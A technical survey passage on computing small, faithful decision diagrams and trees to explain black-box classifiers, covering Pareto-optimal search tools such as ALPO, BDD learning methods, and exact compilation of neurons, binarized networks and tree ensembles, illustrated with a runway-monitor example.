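Torfah and colleagues ran MinDS to find out whether such uneven running times are inherent to the problem. They point out that a direct comparison would be unfair, because no other tool computed the whole Pareto-optimal set. MinDS's running times also varied widely, from under a second to more than 12 minutes on the runway monitor. But both tools rely on MaxSAT solvers, so the variation could come from the solvers rather than the problem.

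MinDS also searches for a different kind of object. A decision set is an unordered collection of rules, each of which a reader can understand separately. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, the paper behind the tool, measures the size of a set by counting every condition and every label. The runway rule has size 10 in this form:

- within 0.5 metres: no alert (size 2)
- morning and within 2.5 metres: no alert (size 3)
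- not morning and not within 0.5 metres: alert (size 3)
- not within 2.5 metres: alert (size 2).

The formula lays out all the rules in one row of slots. Each slot holds a condition or a label, and a label ends the current rule. For every slot, variables record which samples satisfy all the rule's conditions so far. In the version that allows no errors, all samples that reach a label must have that label, and every sample must reach at least one label.

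*Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* also shows that a program can find the smallest rules for each label separately and then combine them. For the runway rule, this means two searches for sets of size 5 instead of one search for a set of size 10. The two smaller searches can take much less effort, because the effort may grow exponentially with size. A decision diagram doesn't split up this way, because the same question nodes lead to both labels.

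The earlier methods could handle only limited problem sizes. To address this, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, present a program that generates candidate rules one at a time and then selects the smallest collection that covers the samples. They report an advantage over earlier SAT-based methods on a wide range of public data sets. Someone who doesn't need a diagram may therefore find a set of rules much easier to compute.

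### ALPO: propose trees, then check them

Synplicate's solver, RC2, starts by trying to satisfy every optional clause. If this is impossible, it finds a group of clauses that conflict, allows one to fail and tries again. A solver of this kind normally has no diagram until it has found the best one, so a user who stops it after 20 minutes may get nothing.

ALPO avoids this by keeping a list of the best trees found so far. It spends half of its time proposing trees with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. Here, the tree starts as one blank node, and each move fills the first blank node with either a label or a predicate. A predicate adds a new blank node for each possible answer.

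In each round, the program does the following.

1. It follows moves that have led to good trees before, but gives extra credit to moves it has rarely tried.
2. It tries a new move.
3. It fills the remaining blank nodes at random until the tree is complete.
4. It computes the tree's fidelity and explainability, and updates its records for all the moves that led there.

The program favours moves that seem likely to enlarge the area under the trade-off curve, because with two scores it can't rank moves by a single average. At each point, it considers only a few moves at first and gradually adds more, so that it doesn't spread its effort over too many options. A completed tree stays on the list until the program finds one that dominates it, so the list never gets worse. But the tree search doesn't show how close the list is to the optimum.

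ALPO spends the other half of the time checking the trees on the list. For each one, a SAT solver looks for a slightly better tree within a small window. If the solver finds one, ALPO replaces the old tree and repeats the check. If the solver proves that there is none, ALPO marks the tree as verified. Trees that the solver runs out of time to check stay in the output as unverified. Each check is a yes/no question, so the solver doesn't have to find the best tree.

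### Local Pareto-optimality and what it gives up

A verified tree is locally Pareto-optimal. Let its scores be c for fidelity and e for explainability, and let the window extend by d in fidelity and h in explainability. The tree is locally Pareto-optimal if the class has no tree with scores c′ and e′ such that

c ≤ c′ ≤ c + d, e ≤ e′ ≤ e + h, and at least one of the two scores is better.

For the runway monitor, d is 0.023, which corresponds to ten samples, and h is 5, the value of one unused node. A tree that matches the same samples with one fewer node would always be inside this window, because removing a node raises the explainability score by 1 to 4 points.

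A much better tree can be outside the window. In the earlier trace, the middle diagram has 0.02 higher fidelity than the spare one. If these were trees and d were 0.01, the spare one could pass the check. ALPO compares the verified trees with each other at the end, so it would remove the spare one if it had also found the middle one. Otherwise, the user would see the spare one marked as verified.

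The check is probably stronger than its definition implies, because a much better tree outside the window often has worse versions inside it. Suppose a verified tree matched 380 of 435 samples and another tree with the same explainability score matched 400. If changing one label in the better tree lost it 12 matches but left its explainability score the same, the changed tree would match 388 samples. That is within ten samples of the first tree, so the solver would have found it or another improvement. The first tree could pass only if no such intermediate version existed, which is likely to be uncommon but is allowed by the definition.

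ALPO also gives up completeness. A user who needs at least 91% fidelity can take the simplest tree that reaches it from Synplicate's full set and know that no simpler tree or diagram in the class reaches that fidelity on the samples. ALPO's set doesn't guarantee this, even if every tree in it is verified, because ALPO may have missed a whole part of the trade-off curve. Widening the window to cover all possible scores would make each verified tree globally Pareto-optimal, but it would also make the solver's task harder and still wouldn't guarantee a complete set.

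Finally, ALPO searches only trees. Its formula includes a constraint that excludes shared nodes, so the version of the runway rule that starts with time uses four of the five permitted question nodes. Joshi and colleagues chose trees because they are the most widely used form in research on explanation.

### ALPO's results

Joshi and colleagues gave ALPO and Synplicate 20 minutes each on a newer computer with 32 GB of memory. They restricted Synplicate to trees as well. The runway monitor was one of their four main benchmarks. For the other three, they trained small neural networks on public data sets and explained those networks.

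| Black box | Predicates | Synplicate | ALPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway monitor and Balance Scale | 3 and 4 | finished: 12 Pareto-optimal points in total | tree search alone found 8 of the 12 |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | returned nothing | at least 4 trees, 2 verified |
| Yeast | 8 | returned nothing | at least 4 trees, 2 verified |

When limited to five minutes, Synplicate still produced results for the runway monitor but found only one tree for Balance Scale and none for the other two benchmarks. ALPO verified fewer trees than before but always returned some. Joshi and colleagues report that 15 further benchmarks support the same conclusions.

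The claim that ALPO comes close to the true optimum rests mainly on the two easier benchmarks, because Synplicate supplied the correct answer only for those. On the runway monitor, all but one of the trees from the first phase were already Pareto-optimal. The solver improved the remaining tree from 0.916 to 0.918, a gain of about one sample, which is far inside the statistical tolerance. The checking phase was therefore useful mainly for confirming that the trees were already good.

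For Car Evaluation and Yeast, four trees are nearly the whole set. Every predicate has the same weight in both, so the explainability score depends only on the number of nodes. With one to five nodes, there are only five possible scores, each with at most one Pareto-optimal pair. The window of 5 covers all five scores, so a verified tree can't be improved by up to ten samples without adding nodes, although a larger improvement is possible in principle.

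Synplicate's failure on Yeast reflects its method more than the difficulty of the problem. Eight predicates with three answers each allow about 9.2 million arrangements of up to five question nodes. For each arrangement, the best label at the end of a route is the most common one among the samples that arrive there. An ordinary program could probably test every arrangement on the network's roughly 590 samples in minutes. This would find all the Pareto-optimal trees for those samples, with no need for local guarantees. Enumeration would have been a useful baseline for trees this small, although it would soon become impractical with larger trees or many more predicates, and would be much harder for diagrams with shared nodes.

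### Exact search without MaxSAT

Trees also allow a much more efficient exact search, because once the first question has divided the samples, the choice of subtree for one group doesn't affect the other groups. A program can compute the best trade-offs for each group, store them and combine them into the best trade-offs for the whole tree. This technique, called dynamic programming, avoids solving the same subproblem twice. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* bases its exact method on it. Some programs add a shortcut for the last two levels of a tree. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* describes one that counts how often pairs of answers occur with each label, then calculates the errors of every two-level tree directly from the counts.

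The same approach should work for the trees that ALPO searches, because the number of matches is a sum over the groups and the explainability score is a sum over the nodes. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* uses yes/no questions, so someone would first have to adapt the method to predicates with several answers. Shared nodes are a bigger obstacle, because a node used by two groups adds to the explainability score only once, and a program can no longer choose the best subtree for each group separately. The MaxSAT formula handles shared nodes without change, which remains a good reason to use it for small decision diagrams.

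No direct successor to ALPO appears to have come out by October 2026. The closest work of that year applies Pareto-optimality to other kinds of explanation. The recourse summaries, for example, balance the burden of the changes people would have to make against how often those changes would reverse the decision. *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Bounia, 2026) looks for small sets of facts that explain a single decision, allowing some error and considering the user's preferences. That would suit a pilot who wants to know why one alert occurred, whereas Synplicate and ALPO summarise the whole monitor.

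## Building diagrams from learned trees and labelled data

Synplicate, the exhaustive search tool, returned nothing within 20 minutes for a network with only six predicates, and a complicated monitor may need a hundred. It takes less computation to query the black box on many inputs, run an ordinary tree-learning program on the inputs and outputs, and merge the repeated parts of the tree. This produces a decision diagram, but not necessarily the best one.

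Building diagrams from learned trees predates the search tools. Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* that most earlier programs for learning decision diagrams first learned a tree and then turned it into a diagram. Tree learners are fast because they are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the labels, divide the data by the answers, and repeat this for each group without revising earlier choices.

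### Merging a tree by hand

When Fremont and colleagues tested the aeroplane's camera system, dark cloud made it perform worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm. Suppose a monitor for daytime runs has learned this pattern. In good light, which means a morning without dark cloud or an afternoon with it, the monitor gives "no alert" if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline. In bad light, the limit is 0.5 metres. A learned tree might test the time, then the cloud, then the position.

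| Time | Dark cloud? | Last question |
|---|---|---|
| morning | yes | within 0.5 m? |
| morning | no | within 2.5 m? |
| afternoon | yes | within 2.5 m? |
| afternoon | no | within 0.5 m? |

The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 question nodes and 8 labels, or 15 nodes in total. Merging starts at the bottom, where the eight labels become two, "alert" and "no alert". The two nodes that test for 0.5 metres now have identical branches, so they become one node, and so do the two that test for 2.5 metres. The two cloud nodes must stay separate, because a "yes" leads to the stricter limit in the morning and the looser one in the afternoon. That leaves 5 question nodes and 2 labels, or 7 nodes, and every input still gets the same label.

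As with the earlier runway rule, a tree that starts with position is smaller. Here it would need only five questions, without any merging. For other rules, every tree is large. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) give the example of conditions on how many features hold. If a monitor raises an alert when at least five of nine sensors report a fault, any tree for it needs at least 251 question nodes. A diagram needs 25, because it can merge all routes that have the same numbers of faults and working sensors so far.

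Vidal and Ferry also point out that deep trees divide the data into many small groups. A learner that merges nodes during training can use the combined samples from several routes to choose the next question or label.

### How a bad order enlarges a diagram

The questions in a BDD appear in the same order on every route, and a poor order can add more nodes than merging removes. M stands for "is it morning?", D for "is there dark cloud?", A for "within 0.5 metres?" and B for "within 2.5 metres?". The merged diagram above uses the order M, D, A, B and has five question nodes.

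With the order M, A, B, D, the cloud question comes last. The label depends on B and D in a different way for each of the four combinations of answers to M and A, so none of the four B nodes can merge. Below them are two D nodes with opposite labels. The diagram has 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 9 nodes, more than the seven in the original tree.

Moving D up one place, to M, A, D, B, reduces the count to eight, and moving D up again brings the count back to five. A standard method called sifting moves one question at a time through the order in this way, swapping neighbours and keeping the best position it finds. It can miss the best overall order, but no known method always finds that order quickly.

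With a bad variable order, a diagram grows quickly as variables are added. Suppose a monitor raises an alert if any of ten sensors is both switched on and out of range. A diagram that tests both conditions for one sensor before moving to the next needs 20 nodes, while one that first tests which sensors are switched on needs 2,046.

Like the BDD in the first section, the nine-node diagram contains paths that no input can follow, because a "yes" to A already determines the answer to B. Removing the two unnecessary B nodes reduces the diagram to seven nodes.

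### Predicate decision diagrams

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) combine these steps in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. A control policy maps each state of a system to an action or a set of permitted actions, much as a classifier maps inputs to labels. The policies they tested were tables produced by programs that compute controllers, and the largest had more than 16 million states.

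The method has five steps.

1. A greedy learner builds a tree that reproduces the whole table. Each question compares one quantity with a threshold, such as "is the temperature at most 19?".
2. Each distinct question in the tree becomes one yes/no variable. The program compiles the tree into a BDD over these variables, with one end label for each set of actions, and merges identical parts.
3. Sifting looks for a better order.
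4. The program follows each route from the top and checks whether the next answer is compatible with the earlier ones. If only one answer is possible, it removes the question and connects the route to the branch for that answer.
5. The table doesn't list every conceivable state. The program gives the unlisted states whatever actions make the diagram smaller.

The older alternative is a bit-level BDD, which stores each number in binary and tests one digit at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the comparison with 19 takes at least five such tests, and few readers could recognise a temperature limit in them.

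The next table gives the number of question nodes after each step for six of their 25 benchmarks.

| Policy | Tree | Compiled | Reordered | Impossible routes removed | Final | Bit-level BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms | 8,648 | 1,332 | 419 | 344 | 344 | 1,102 |
| traffic_30m | 6,286 | 11,088 | 5,461 | 2,497 | 2,350 | 4,522 |
| cartpole | 126 | 206 | 172 | 133 | 126 | 197 |
| cdrive.10 | 1,200 | 9,442 | 3,828 | 3,828 | 1,200 | 6,151 |
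| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 2,490 | 14,857 | 6,648 | 6,504 | 3,635 | 39,436 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 85,685 | 1,304,402 | 496,033 | 73,139 | 72,192 | 59,217 |

In most cases, forcing the tree into one order first makes it larger, and the later steps do little more than reverse that growth. The final diagram is smaller than the tree for 8 policies, the same size for 8 and larger for 9. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the diagrams are 16% smaller than the trees on average (a geometric mean), but this figure depends on two policies. Without 10rooms the average reduction is about 4%, and without traffic_30m as well it is almost zero.

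The tree for the 10rooms policy shrinks so much when converted to a diagram because it uses only 18 different questions in 8,648 nodes. The tree for another policy, dcdc, has 122 different questions in 135 nodes, so almost nothing can be merged. Counting the distinct questions is therefore a quick first check of whether a tree will shrink, although repetition doesn't guarantee a smaller diagram. The tree for exploding-blocksworld.5 repeats 56 questions across 2,490 nodes, but its diagram is 46% larger.

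The advantage over bit-level BDDs is clearer, as the new diagrams are 77% smaller on average and larger in only two cases. For 10rooms, however, an appendix also lists a bit-level diagram from earlier work with 149 nodes. That is fewer than the 344 above, but the diagram may represent a simplified policy.

These counts leave out the end labels. When Chakraborty and colleagues include them, 17 of the 25 diagrams are larger than their trees, mainly because the software uses extra nodes to spell out each action. For cdrive.10, the software adds 454,579 nodes to the diagram's 1,200 questions. Using one end node for each of the 952 distinct actions would bring the total to 2,152, fewer than the tree's 2,401. A monitor with two labels avoids this problem.

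Chakraborty and colleagues measured explainability by size and did not test the diagrams on readers. In one small example that is easy to follow, a car has to reach a destination on roads where it may get a flat tyre, and the diagram's 13 questions amount to "follow this path and pick up a spare tyre wherever there is one". But only 5 of the 25 diagrams have fewer than 40 questions. To get a one-page explanation, an engineer would have to limit the size of the tree before merging it, and accept that the result no longer matches the black box everywhere.

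### Learning a small BDD directly

Other programs search for a BDD that fits labelled examples without first learning a tree. In *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams for Interpretable Machine Learning Classification*, Cabodi, Camurati and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest BDD that classifies every training example correctly. Their program uses a SAT solver to check whether a BDD with 3 nodes exists, counting the labels as nodes. It doubles the number of nodes until one does, then narrows the range to find the minimum. The method doesn't limit the BDD's depth, and the solver determines the order of the questions.

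The method scales very poorly. On breast-cancer data with 41 yes/no features, the program solved all 20 random samples of 26 records, producing BDDs with 6.5 nodes on average. With 53 records, it solved only 7 of 20 within three hours. Cabodi and colleagues report that the smallest BDDs have fewer nodes on average than the smallest trees from earlier work, but they don't compare their accuracy.

They also offer a fast approximate method that lets inputs outside the training data take either label, as in step 5 above. On a credit data set, this shrank a BDD from 93,005 nodes to 215, but accuracy on new cases fell from 70% to 65%. Accuracy rose on another data set, so the effect of such free choices is hard to predict.

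Hu, Huguet and Siala (2022), in *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for Classification*, fix the diagram's depth instead and allow mistakes. They use a MaxSAT solver to select a given number of features, order them, and assign a label to every combination of their values so that as many examples as possible are classified correctly. The method doesn't minimise the number of nodes, which follows from the labels.

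The runway rule from the first section, "A or (M and B)", shows how. With the questions in the order M, B, A, and with 1 for "no alert" and 0 for "alert", the labels for the eight combinations of answers, from no-no-no to yes-yes-yes, form the string 01010111. The first half, 0101, applies when M is "no". It repeats 01, so B makes no difference there and only A needs to be asked. The second half, 0111, applies when M is "yes". It splits into 01 and 11, so B matters. Each distinct string whose halves differ becomes a question node. The strings 01010111, 0111 and 01 meet this condition, which gives the three-node diagram from the first section.

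Some positions in the string have no examples, such as those for planes within 0.5 metres but not within 2.5, so the solver fills them in arbitrarily. After solving, Hu and colleagues mark these positions as unknown and choose values that allow more merging. In the runway string, changing the entry for "morning, not B, A" to 0 turns the 01 in the second half into 00. A "no" to B then leads straight to "alert", which removes the unnecessary step in the original BDD.

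Hu and colleagues compared their BDDs with trees from a similar MaxSAT method on 15 data sets, with depths from 2 to 6 and 15 minutes of solving time. The BDDs are always smaller when labels are counted as nodes, as they are in the paper. This count favours BDDs, because a BDD has only two label nodes, while a tree has one more label node than it has question nodes. The table below therefore gives only question nodes, calculated from the paper's averages.

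| Data set and depth | BDD accuracy | Tree accuracy | BDD questions | Tree questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames, 2 | 77.0% | 86.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Chess endgames, 4 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Heart disease, 3 | 83.4% | 76.6% | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 4 | 74.2% | 78.7% | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 6 | 80.1% | 80.9% | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| DNA sequences, 4 | 88.0% | 85.6% | 5.2 | 7.8 |
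| DNA sequences, 6 | 61.9% | 59.0% | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The BDDs and trees usually have similar accuracy on new cases. The BDDs tend to have fewer questions at small depths, but sometimes not at depth 6. The same depth limit also restricts a BDD more than a tree. At depth 2, a BDD can use only two features while a tree can use three, which may explain the gap in the first row.

In the last row, the solver ran out of time. A BDD of depth 6 can represent any BDD of depth 4, so the best possible training accuracy can't fall as depth increases. But the training accuracy of the BDDs the solver found fell from 88% to 63%, which means that it stopped far from the optimum.

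### Optimal decision diagrams

Unlike a BDD, a general decision diagram can have a different order of questions on each route. Florio and colleagues search this larger class with mixed-integer programming, which optimises a formula under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The user sets the number of layers and the maximum number of nodes in each. The program chooses the questions and connections that minimise the share of errors plus a penalty on the number of nodes. Because it minimises a weighted sum, each run returns one diagram, and the method cannot find some good compromises between accuracy and size.

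A greedy method builds a starting diagram by merging groups of samples whenever a layer would become too wide. The solver then has ten minutes to improve it. In tests on 54 data sets, with at most 15 question nodes, the solver proved its diagram optimal in 32% of runs.

Florio and colleagues compared diagrams with trees on the 18 data sets for which they could consistently find the optimum of both. Accuracy was about the same when each question used one feature, but the diagrams were more accurate when questions could combine several features in a weighted sum. Weighted sums make the diagrams less useful as explanations, because a question such as "is 0.3 × time + 0.7 × distance at least 0.4?" is much harder to understand than one about distance alone.

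Few methods have followed. In July 2026, Vidal and Ferry listed three approaches to training optimal decision diagrams: the MaxSAT method of Hu and colleagues, the program of Florio and colleagues, and a 2025 branch-and-bound method by Komusiewicz and colleagues, which discards groups of diagrams that can't contain the best one. By comparison, they cite dozens of papers on optimal trees. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) solves a related problem. It starts from a known logical formula, rather than learning one from data, and finds the diagram with the lowest expected cost of answering the questions. This could help an operator who already has a rule and wants to apply it with as few checks as possible.

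### What changes when a black box supplies the labels

The direct learners were meant to produce stand-alone classifiers, trained on records of real outcomes. When the labels come from a black box instead, accuracy on those labels measures fidelity to the black box, and some of the usual difficulties disappear. Records contain mistakes, so a model that matches them perfectly may have learned those mistakes. A deterministic black box always gives the same answer to the same input, and the diagram should describe any oddities in its answers. If few samples reach some part of a tree, the engineer can generate more inputs of that kind and query the black box on them, which is rarely possible with medical records.

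Predicates can make the samples inconsistent again, however. If samples in the same cell have different labels, no diagram can match them all, and the method of Cabodi and colleagues fails. The engineer could first replace the labels in each cell with the most common one. A diagram that matched all the new labels would then reach the fidelity ceiling on those samples. The runway monitor would have up to 72 labelled cells, which may already be near the limit for Cabodi and colleagues' solver.

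The other danger is treating every missing input as one whose label doesn't matter. A state may be missing from a control policy's table because the system can never reach it, in which case its label doesn't matter. But an input may be missing from a sample of queries only because nobody drew it. If all the queries come from a daylight simulator, step 5 could label night runs in whatever way saves a node, although the monitor gives them a definite label. For a safety monitor, the free choices should be limited to impossible combinations, such as "within 0.5 metres but not within 2.5". Removing impossible routes, merging and reordering are safe because they don't change the label of any possible input.

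### When to use this approach

Exhaustive search is better when there are only a few predicates and the reader wants at most about seven questions. Learning a tree first makes sense with many predicates or very many samples. For one of Chakraborty and colleagues' policies, which has 104,892 states, the learner built a tree with 169 distinct questions in 23 seconds. The later steps can be much slower. Reordering took 12 minutes for that policy, and compiling the largest tree took nine hours.

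The engineer gives up the full set of trade-offs and the guarantee that no other diagram in the class is both simpler and more faithful. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) points out that a greedy tree can in theory be arbitrarily larger than the best one. A greedy learner can also miss a pattern. In the example with good and bad light, suppose that half the runs are in the morning, half have dark cloud, and the two are independent. Among planes that start between 0.5 and 2.5 metres out, half the morning runs and half the afternoon runs are alerts, as are half the runs with dark cloud and half those without. Neither question seems to help on its own, so a learner that stops when no single question helps would miss the pattern that depends on both.

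Starting from an optimal tree avoids this, and *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* reports that the best programs can now find such trees for hundreds of thousands of samples. But merging an optimal tree doesn't always give the best diagram, because a larger tree with more repetition can shrink to a smaller diagram. Ordinary tree learners don't reward repetition. As future work, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest a learner that does.

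The finished diagram can be tested on new queries as before. The two approaches also combine well. Hu and colleagues used a quick greedy tree only to select features, then passed these to the MaxSAT solver. Accuracy was about as good as with all the features, and better on data sets with many features. An engineer could do the same with a large monitor by learning a tree from its outputs, keeping the five or six most useful questions, and searching exhaustively for the best small diagrams that use them.

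## Compiling a model exactly into a diagram

Most of the diagrams so far imitate a black box from its answers to queries, so they come with a fidelity score and a margin of error. If an engineer can inspect the model's internals and its inputs are discrete, meaning that each has a finite set of values, a program can instead compile the model, which means converting it into a diagram that gives the same label on every possible input. Fidelity is then 100% under any distribution, and no samples are needed to establish it. However, the diagram may need millions of nodes to reproduce the model's behaviour.

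Darwiche (2023) makes the same distinction in *Logic for Explainable AI*. Explanations built from a model's internals usually have hard guarantees, while those built only from queries to the model are approximate but tend to work for larger models.

A model with numerical inputs can still be compiled exactly if it only compares them with thresholds. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that compares a person's age with 18 and 40 and their body mass index with 25, 27 and 30. These thresholds give 3 × 4 = 12 cells, which describe the tree exactly. The runway monitor is also a decision tree, and predicates that used all of its thresholds would have a fidelity ceiling of 100%.

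### Compiling one neuron by hand

A simple neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum reaches a threshold. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give an example with three yes/no inputs. Suppose it is a tiny runway monitor. E stands for "is it early morning?", D for "is there dark cloud?" and A for "does the plane start within 0.5 metres?". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the neuron raises an alert when

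1.15 × E + 0.95 × D − 1.05 × A ≥ 0.52.

A full tree that tests E, D and A in that order has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision nodes. The compiler avoids building it by keeping a running sum. After E and D, four sums are possible.

| Answers so far | Running sum | Label if A is "no" | Label if A is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E yes, D yes | 2.10 | alert | alert |
| E yes, D no | 1.15 | alert | no alert |
| E no, D yes | 0.95 | alert | no alert |
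| E no, D no | 0 | no alert | no alert |

The middle two rows have different sums but the same outcomes, so they share one A node. The other two rows lead straight to a label. The finished BDD has one E node, two D nodes and one A node. Either early morning or dark cloud is enough for an alert, unless the plane starts close to the centreline, when both are needed.

The compiler can find the rows to merge without trying every outcome. Only A remains, and it either lowers the sum by 1.05 or leaves it unchanged, so every sum from 0.52 to just under 1.57 leads to the same two outcomes. In a larger neuron, the compiler adds one question at a time and, after each one, merges all routes whose sums fall in the same range.

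Merging limits the size of the diagram. After i of n questions, there are at most 2^i routes, which differ only in their running sums. The remaining n − i questions can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, so the label is still open in at most 2^(n−i) − 1 ranges of the running sum. The diagram is therefore widest in the middle, at about 2^(n/2) nodes. For 16 questions, the two limits together allow at most 757 question nodes, compared with 65,535 in a full tree.

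If the weights are whole numbers, the running sum takes fewer values and the limit can be much lower. It is then proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Multiplying the weights and threshold by a power of ten and dropping any remaining decimals gives whole numbers. In the example, multiplying by 10 gives weights of 11, 9 and −10, a threshold of 5 and the same diagram. Dropping the decimals without multiplying gives weights of 1, 0 and −1 and a threshold of 0, and the resulting neuron mislabels two of the eight inputs.

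Shi and colleagues tested this shortcut on a neuron that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s using 256 black-or-white pixels. For 256 inputs, 2^(n/2) has 39 digits. The neuron classified 98.6% of test images correctly with two digits of precision in the weights, and about 97.8% with one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The smaller diagrams represent the truncated neuron exactly but only approximate the original. How closely they do so is unclear, because the percentages measure how often the truncated neuron was correct, not how often it agreed with the original.

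### Bayesian network classifiers

Chan and Darwiche introduced this way of merging in 2003 for naive Bayes classifiers, which calculate the probability of a label by treating each answer as a separate piece of evidence. Each answer raises or lowers the log-odds, a rescaled probability, by a fixed amount. The label depends on whether the total reaches a threshold, as a neuron's output does.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) compiles a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a US House member's party from 16 votes with 91.0% accuracy. The diagram has 630 nodes, about a hundredth of the size of the full tree. This is not far below 757, the maximum for a weighted sum of 16 votes, so the classifier has little regularity beyond what any weighted sum has.

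They also extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, in which hidden variables group related features. The size limit for these classifiers is higher, about 2^(3n/4) for yes/no features. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) handles classifiers with more than two labels and reports a significant speedup over earlier work. It compiles each label into a logical circuit instead of a decision diagram.

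### Neural networks with yes/no signals

The same approach works for a whole network if its inputs are yes/no and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues compile each neuron, then combine the results from the inputs to the output, following the network's connections. This produces a sentential decision diagram (SDD), whose nodes can test whole conditions, such as "early morning and dark cloud", instead of single variables. An SDD can be exponentially smaller than a BDD for the same function.

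Their main example is a neural network that distinguishes 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 pixels and is right on 98.74% of test images. Its SDD has 5,900 nodes and covers all 2^256 possible images. They trained the network with neurons that give graded outputs and then replaced them with yes/no neurons. The SDD exactly represents the network after this change, which may differ from the one they trained.

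Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compiled binarized networks, in which every weight is also either +1 or −1. Each neuron then only counts how many inputs match the signs of their weights. One such neuron has a small diagram, like the 25-node diagram in the previous section for "at least five of nine sensors report a fault". Combining many neurons is difficult because the diagram has to track which of their outputs occur together. The table shows the team's results for networks that recognise all ten digits, compiled over every possible input.

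| Pixels | Neurons in each later layer | Accuracy | BDD nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20, 10 | 12% | 288 | almost none |
| 16 | 32, 10 | 29% | 18,864 | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 64, 32, 10 | 25% | 17,636 | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 15, 10, 10 | 27% | 152.8 million | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10, 10 | 49% | none | stopped after 8 hours |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so none of the networks the tool could fully compile was much use for reading digits.

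For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compile only a region of the input space, such as all images that differ from a given image in at most six pixels. For a network with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers and 88% accuracy, such a region contains about 319 trillion images, and compiling it took 2.9 million nodes and four minutes on average. The diagram is exact inside the region but gives no information about images outside it.

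The number of inputs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to compile. The tool ran out of memory on all ten regions of the same kind for a network with 100 input pixels and 100 neurons in its hidden layer. The 784-pixel network has at most 50 neurons in a layer. The number of connections probably matters too. Each first-layer neuron takes only nine pixels as input in the 256-pixel network of Shi and colleagues, whereas it takes all the pixels in the binarized networks. Training also affects the diagram's size unpredictably. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell 1s from 2s, starting from different random values, and the resulting SDDs had 1,298 and 203 nodes.

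### Tree ensembles

To understand how a random forest votes, a reader has to follow all its trees at once, even if each tree is readable. Murtovi's TU Dortmund thesis, *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (2025), develops methods for merging the trees into one diagram with the same behaviour. The method resembles the one for a neuron, but keeps a running count of votes instead of a running sum. The compiler combines the trees one after another, replaces the final counts with the winning label, and merges everything that leads to the same result. It also removes routes that no input can follow.

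Murtovi illustrates this with a forest of four trees that identifies three species of iris. The trees contain 11 questions in total, and the merged diagram has two. If the petal is shorter than 2.5 cm, the label is "setosa". Otherwise, the label is "versicolor" if the petal is narrower than 1.75 cm and "virginica" if it isn't. The diagram can be this small because many combinations of votes have the same winner, and it doesn't have to distinguish them.

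Once 51 of 100 trees have voted for a label, the other 49 can't change the result, so the compiler can leave out their questions on that route. Murtovi calls this early stopping and also applies it to gradient boosted trees, which add up numerical scores instead of votes. The thesis, which builds on papers from 2022 to 2025, reports compilation more than ten times faster. Once the diagram exists, generating an explanation takes a small fraction of the time that the best solver-based methods need.

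Large forests remain expensive. Each tree brings its own thresholds, and Darwiche mentions forests that divide a single feature into thousands of ranges.

### Questions that become easy

Nobody can read an exact diagram with 5,900 nodes, but a program can use it to answer questions about the model, often by visiting each node once. To count the input combinations that lead to an alert in the neuron example, the program starts with a share of 1 at the top and sends half down each branch. A quarter of all combinations reach "alert" through early morning and dark cloud. Half reach the shared A node, and half of those go on to "alert". The total is a half, or four of the eight combinations. The same procedure works for 256 input variables, where listing every combination is impossible.

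The branches can also have unequal shares of the runs. Suppose that 10% of runs are in the early morning, 20% have dark cloud, 95% start within 0.5 metres, and these three conditions are independent. The neuron then raises an alert on exactly 3.3% of runs.

The table compares several such questions. "Hard" means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

| Question | On the network | On a compiled diagram |
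|---|---|---|
| How many inputs get each label? | hard | one pass |
| How many answers must change before this input gets another label? | hard | one pass |
| Does the model ignore this feature completely? | hard, even for one neuron | one pass |
| What is one sufficient reason for this label? | hard | polynomial time |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | hard | still hard |
| What are the exact Shapley scores? | hard | polynomial time, if features are independent |
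| How many changes does the average input need? | hard | no guarantee |

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that fixes the label whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped. For one Republican in the voting data, the classifier's decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest two each list nine of the 16 votes. For an image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels are sufficient. They drew an image that keeps those pixels white but looks like a 1 to a person, and the network still labels it 0. The SDD also proved that the network ignores a block of pixels near the middle of the image, which random queries could only suggest.

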